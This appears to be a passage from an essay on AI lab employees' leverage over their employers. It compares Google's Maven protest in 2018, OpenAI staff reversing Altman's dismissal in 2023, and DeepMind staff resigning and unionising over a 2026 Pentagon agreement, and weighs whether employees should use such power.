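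Belfield's third factor, dependence on skilled staff, is changing fastest. In 2020 an AI company could not run with only a few employees. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was shrinking workforces and had made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's work on Maven. But a laboratory that needs fewer people may depend more on each remaining expert, at least until AI can do their work too. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can call researchers replaceable.

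Belfield expected a growing supply of graduates to weaken employees' position in the labour market unless demand kept pace. By 2026, that position varied widely between employees. Meta had cut 10% of its staff, and union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). DeepMind, by contrast, has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people, according to Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the union. A leading researcher's threat to leave is therefore more credible than an ordinary software engineer's.

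Belfield thought researchers were fairly willing to leave their employers, but warned that a larger field might be less united than one whose members had met at the same small conferences for years. The field has grown a great deal since 2019, and today's researchers may be either more or less committed than Zhang's respondents were.

### Waiting for others to move

Commitment is also hard to measure one person at a time, because a researcher may be willing to resign only if enough colleagues do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of behavior in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

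In a team of ten researchers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with a threshold of 0 resigns whatever the others do. That departure leads the person with a threshold of 1 to resign, the two departures lead the next person to resign, and so on until all ten have left. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first researcher would resign, because each of the other nine would need at least two departures.

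The two teams have almost the same opinions, and every member of both could truthfully say "I would resign", since each would do so in some circumstances. Zhang and colleagues did not ask how many coworkers would have to resign first, so the answers to their question could not have shown the difference between the two teams.

People who will join a protest only once enough colleagues have joined need to see what their colleagues are doing. An open letter helps because people give up less by signing than by resigning, and everyone can see how many have signed. Secrecy has the opposite effect. In May 2026 a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard of Google's new Pentagon agreement, and that some didn't know there was a letter against it.

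### Google and Project Maven, 2018

News of Google's part in Maven came out in March 2018, and by April more than 3,000 employees had signed the letter against it. They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy never to "build warfare technology" (quoted in In These Times). Several employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and in October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

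The employees got most of what they wanted, but not permanently. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and its new AI principles ruled out weapons and some surveillance but not all military work. In February 2025 it removed both restrictions from its public principles.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's staff got their board's decision reversed much faster. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board. Hardly anyone resigned, which shows that a believable threat to leave can be enough to change a decision.

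The threat was believable partly because employees had little to lose financially by carrying it out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to everyone who left. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, which Altman's dismissal had put in doubt, so staying under the old board could have cost them more than leaving. The dispute was about who should lead the company, so the episode is weak evidence of how many of the same people would give up their pay over a weapons project if no rich company were waiting to hire them.

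### Google and the Pentagon, 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google was negotiating a similar agreement, which some of its researchers tried to stop.

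Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Turner wrote in Transformer that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied. Turner also appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support killer robots. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that he used his influence to stop Google's own deal.

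When news of the likely agreement leaked in late April, about 600 employees signed a letter opposing it. Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a third of the number collected over Maven.

The resignations came slowly, and a count made in May would have missed all four described here. A Google director left in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and Turner published his reasons for leaving in July. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, said in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*), but did not resign until October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally left on 20 October. *Google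 DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel.

In October the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Kirsch told the BBC that this oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified work.

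Nobody can calculate a follow-through rate from these numbers, because the letter's signers had not said they would resign. The agreement also differs from the scenario in Zhang's survey. Google sold access to a general-purpose model, under terms saying it "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A researcher who would resign over such weapons could reasonably have thought that the agreement did not yet justify resigning.

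The Pentagon agreement appears to be unchanged, but the protesters have won a smaller concession. Liguori had publicised a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that banned staff for life from disparaging the company. On 5 November, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would drop the restriction for new hires but not change existing contracts. A day later, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that an executive had told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving.

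DeepMind's UK staff are also trying to unionise. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the effort as a bid for the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot covering about 1,000 people, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn reports that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, but management argues that they can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Management may be right about the law, since the committee's procedure guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. A union could still give employees a safer way to find out how many colleagues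 agree with them.

### Comparing the three disputes

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Consumer services; wide press coverage | Consumer services; customers could have followed the staff to Microsoft | Consumer services; less outcry than over OpenAI's deal |
| Structure of bargaining | No recognised union, but open internal channels | No union, but the largest investor offered support | No recognised union, fewer internal channels, a lifelong gag clause |
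| Dependence on skilled staff | High | Almost everyone threatened to go at once | High for top researchers, but automation is advancing |
| Labour market | Strong | Jobs already on offer | Strong for top researchers, weaker for many engineers |
| Commitment | Over 3,000 signatures, several resignations | Over 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | About 1,000 signatures, at least four resignations |
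| Outcome | Contract not renewed | Chief executive reinstated | Agreement signed |

Google's staff were in a weaker position in 2026 than in 2018 on almost every row of the table, which may be enough to explain why they lost. But the table leaves out what Google stood to lose by giving in. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and lose little more than a contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026 it had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, and its managers could reasonably have feared the same treatment more than the loss of a few researchers.

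Belfield's appendix treats government, management and employees as three players who can each block a change. At the time, few leading American AI organisations worked on autonomous weapons, and employees were helping to keep it that way. In 2026 Google changed its position without its employees' agreement, so they had no veto on this question at least.

The three famous disputes are not a representative sample, because they were large and public, and any number of quieter objections may have succeeded or failed without being reported. One lesser-known protest succeeded. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected that its new centre was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. Belfield reports that KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. None of the 50 had to resign, and the many academics in Zhang's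 survey could also refuse to collaborate. Several factors also changed together between 2018 and 2026, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered most.

### Should employees use this power?

People who favour employee power argue that researchers understand the technology and that other checks are weak. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology develop first. The Google agreement partly supports the claim that other checks are weak. Legal experts told Nolan that the agreement's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons don't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read it as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. The claim about researchers' understanding is weaker, because they know what a model can do but can't see what the military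 does with it on a classified network.

The main objection is that elected governments should decide defence policy. When Microsoft employees protested in 2019 against a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. One reply is that a researcher who refuses to build something has not overruled the government, which can hire someone else. This reply is weaker when employees campaign to stop the company from doing the work at all. Nadella's argument is more persuasive when a legislature has debated how the technology will be used than when the only limits on its use are in a contract that the public has not seen in full.

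A second objection is that the work will go to a less careful company. Nolan notes that Google can now point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. Maven continued after Google left, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with far fewer qualms about defence work, later supplied its main software. Belfield nevertheless credits the protests with pausing the relationship between the US military and technology companies, and perhaps making it more complicated in the long term. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried that if every laboratory accepts loose terms now, it will be harder to tighten them when the models are more capable. On balance, the objection seems strong against a protest at one company when several rivals have already signed. It would be much weaker if researchers at all of these companies refused the work, but they have not tried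 that.

Hirschman also pointed out that the people who care most are often the first to leave, so exit can deprive an organisation of its best critics. Liguori told Breese that there was value in fighting from the inside, and she stayed until she found it unbearable. Yet her public resignation seems to have done more to loosen the gag clause than her months of internal campaigning did to change the company's military work. Turner puts more weight on leaving, and criticises Dean for remaining at Google despite his pledge. Someone as senior as Dean could probably achieve more by staying, if Google's managers believe he might leave.

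Employees will also not necessarily use their power in favour of caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced out most of the directors who had dismissed Altman. The board belonged to a non-profit whose job was to put the organisation's mission ahead of profit. Even some organisers doubt that protest is a good long-term safeguard. Two Google employees who campaigned in 2018 against a censored search engine for China called opposing one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", in an email quoted by Belfield.
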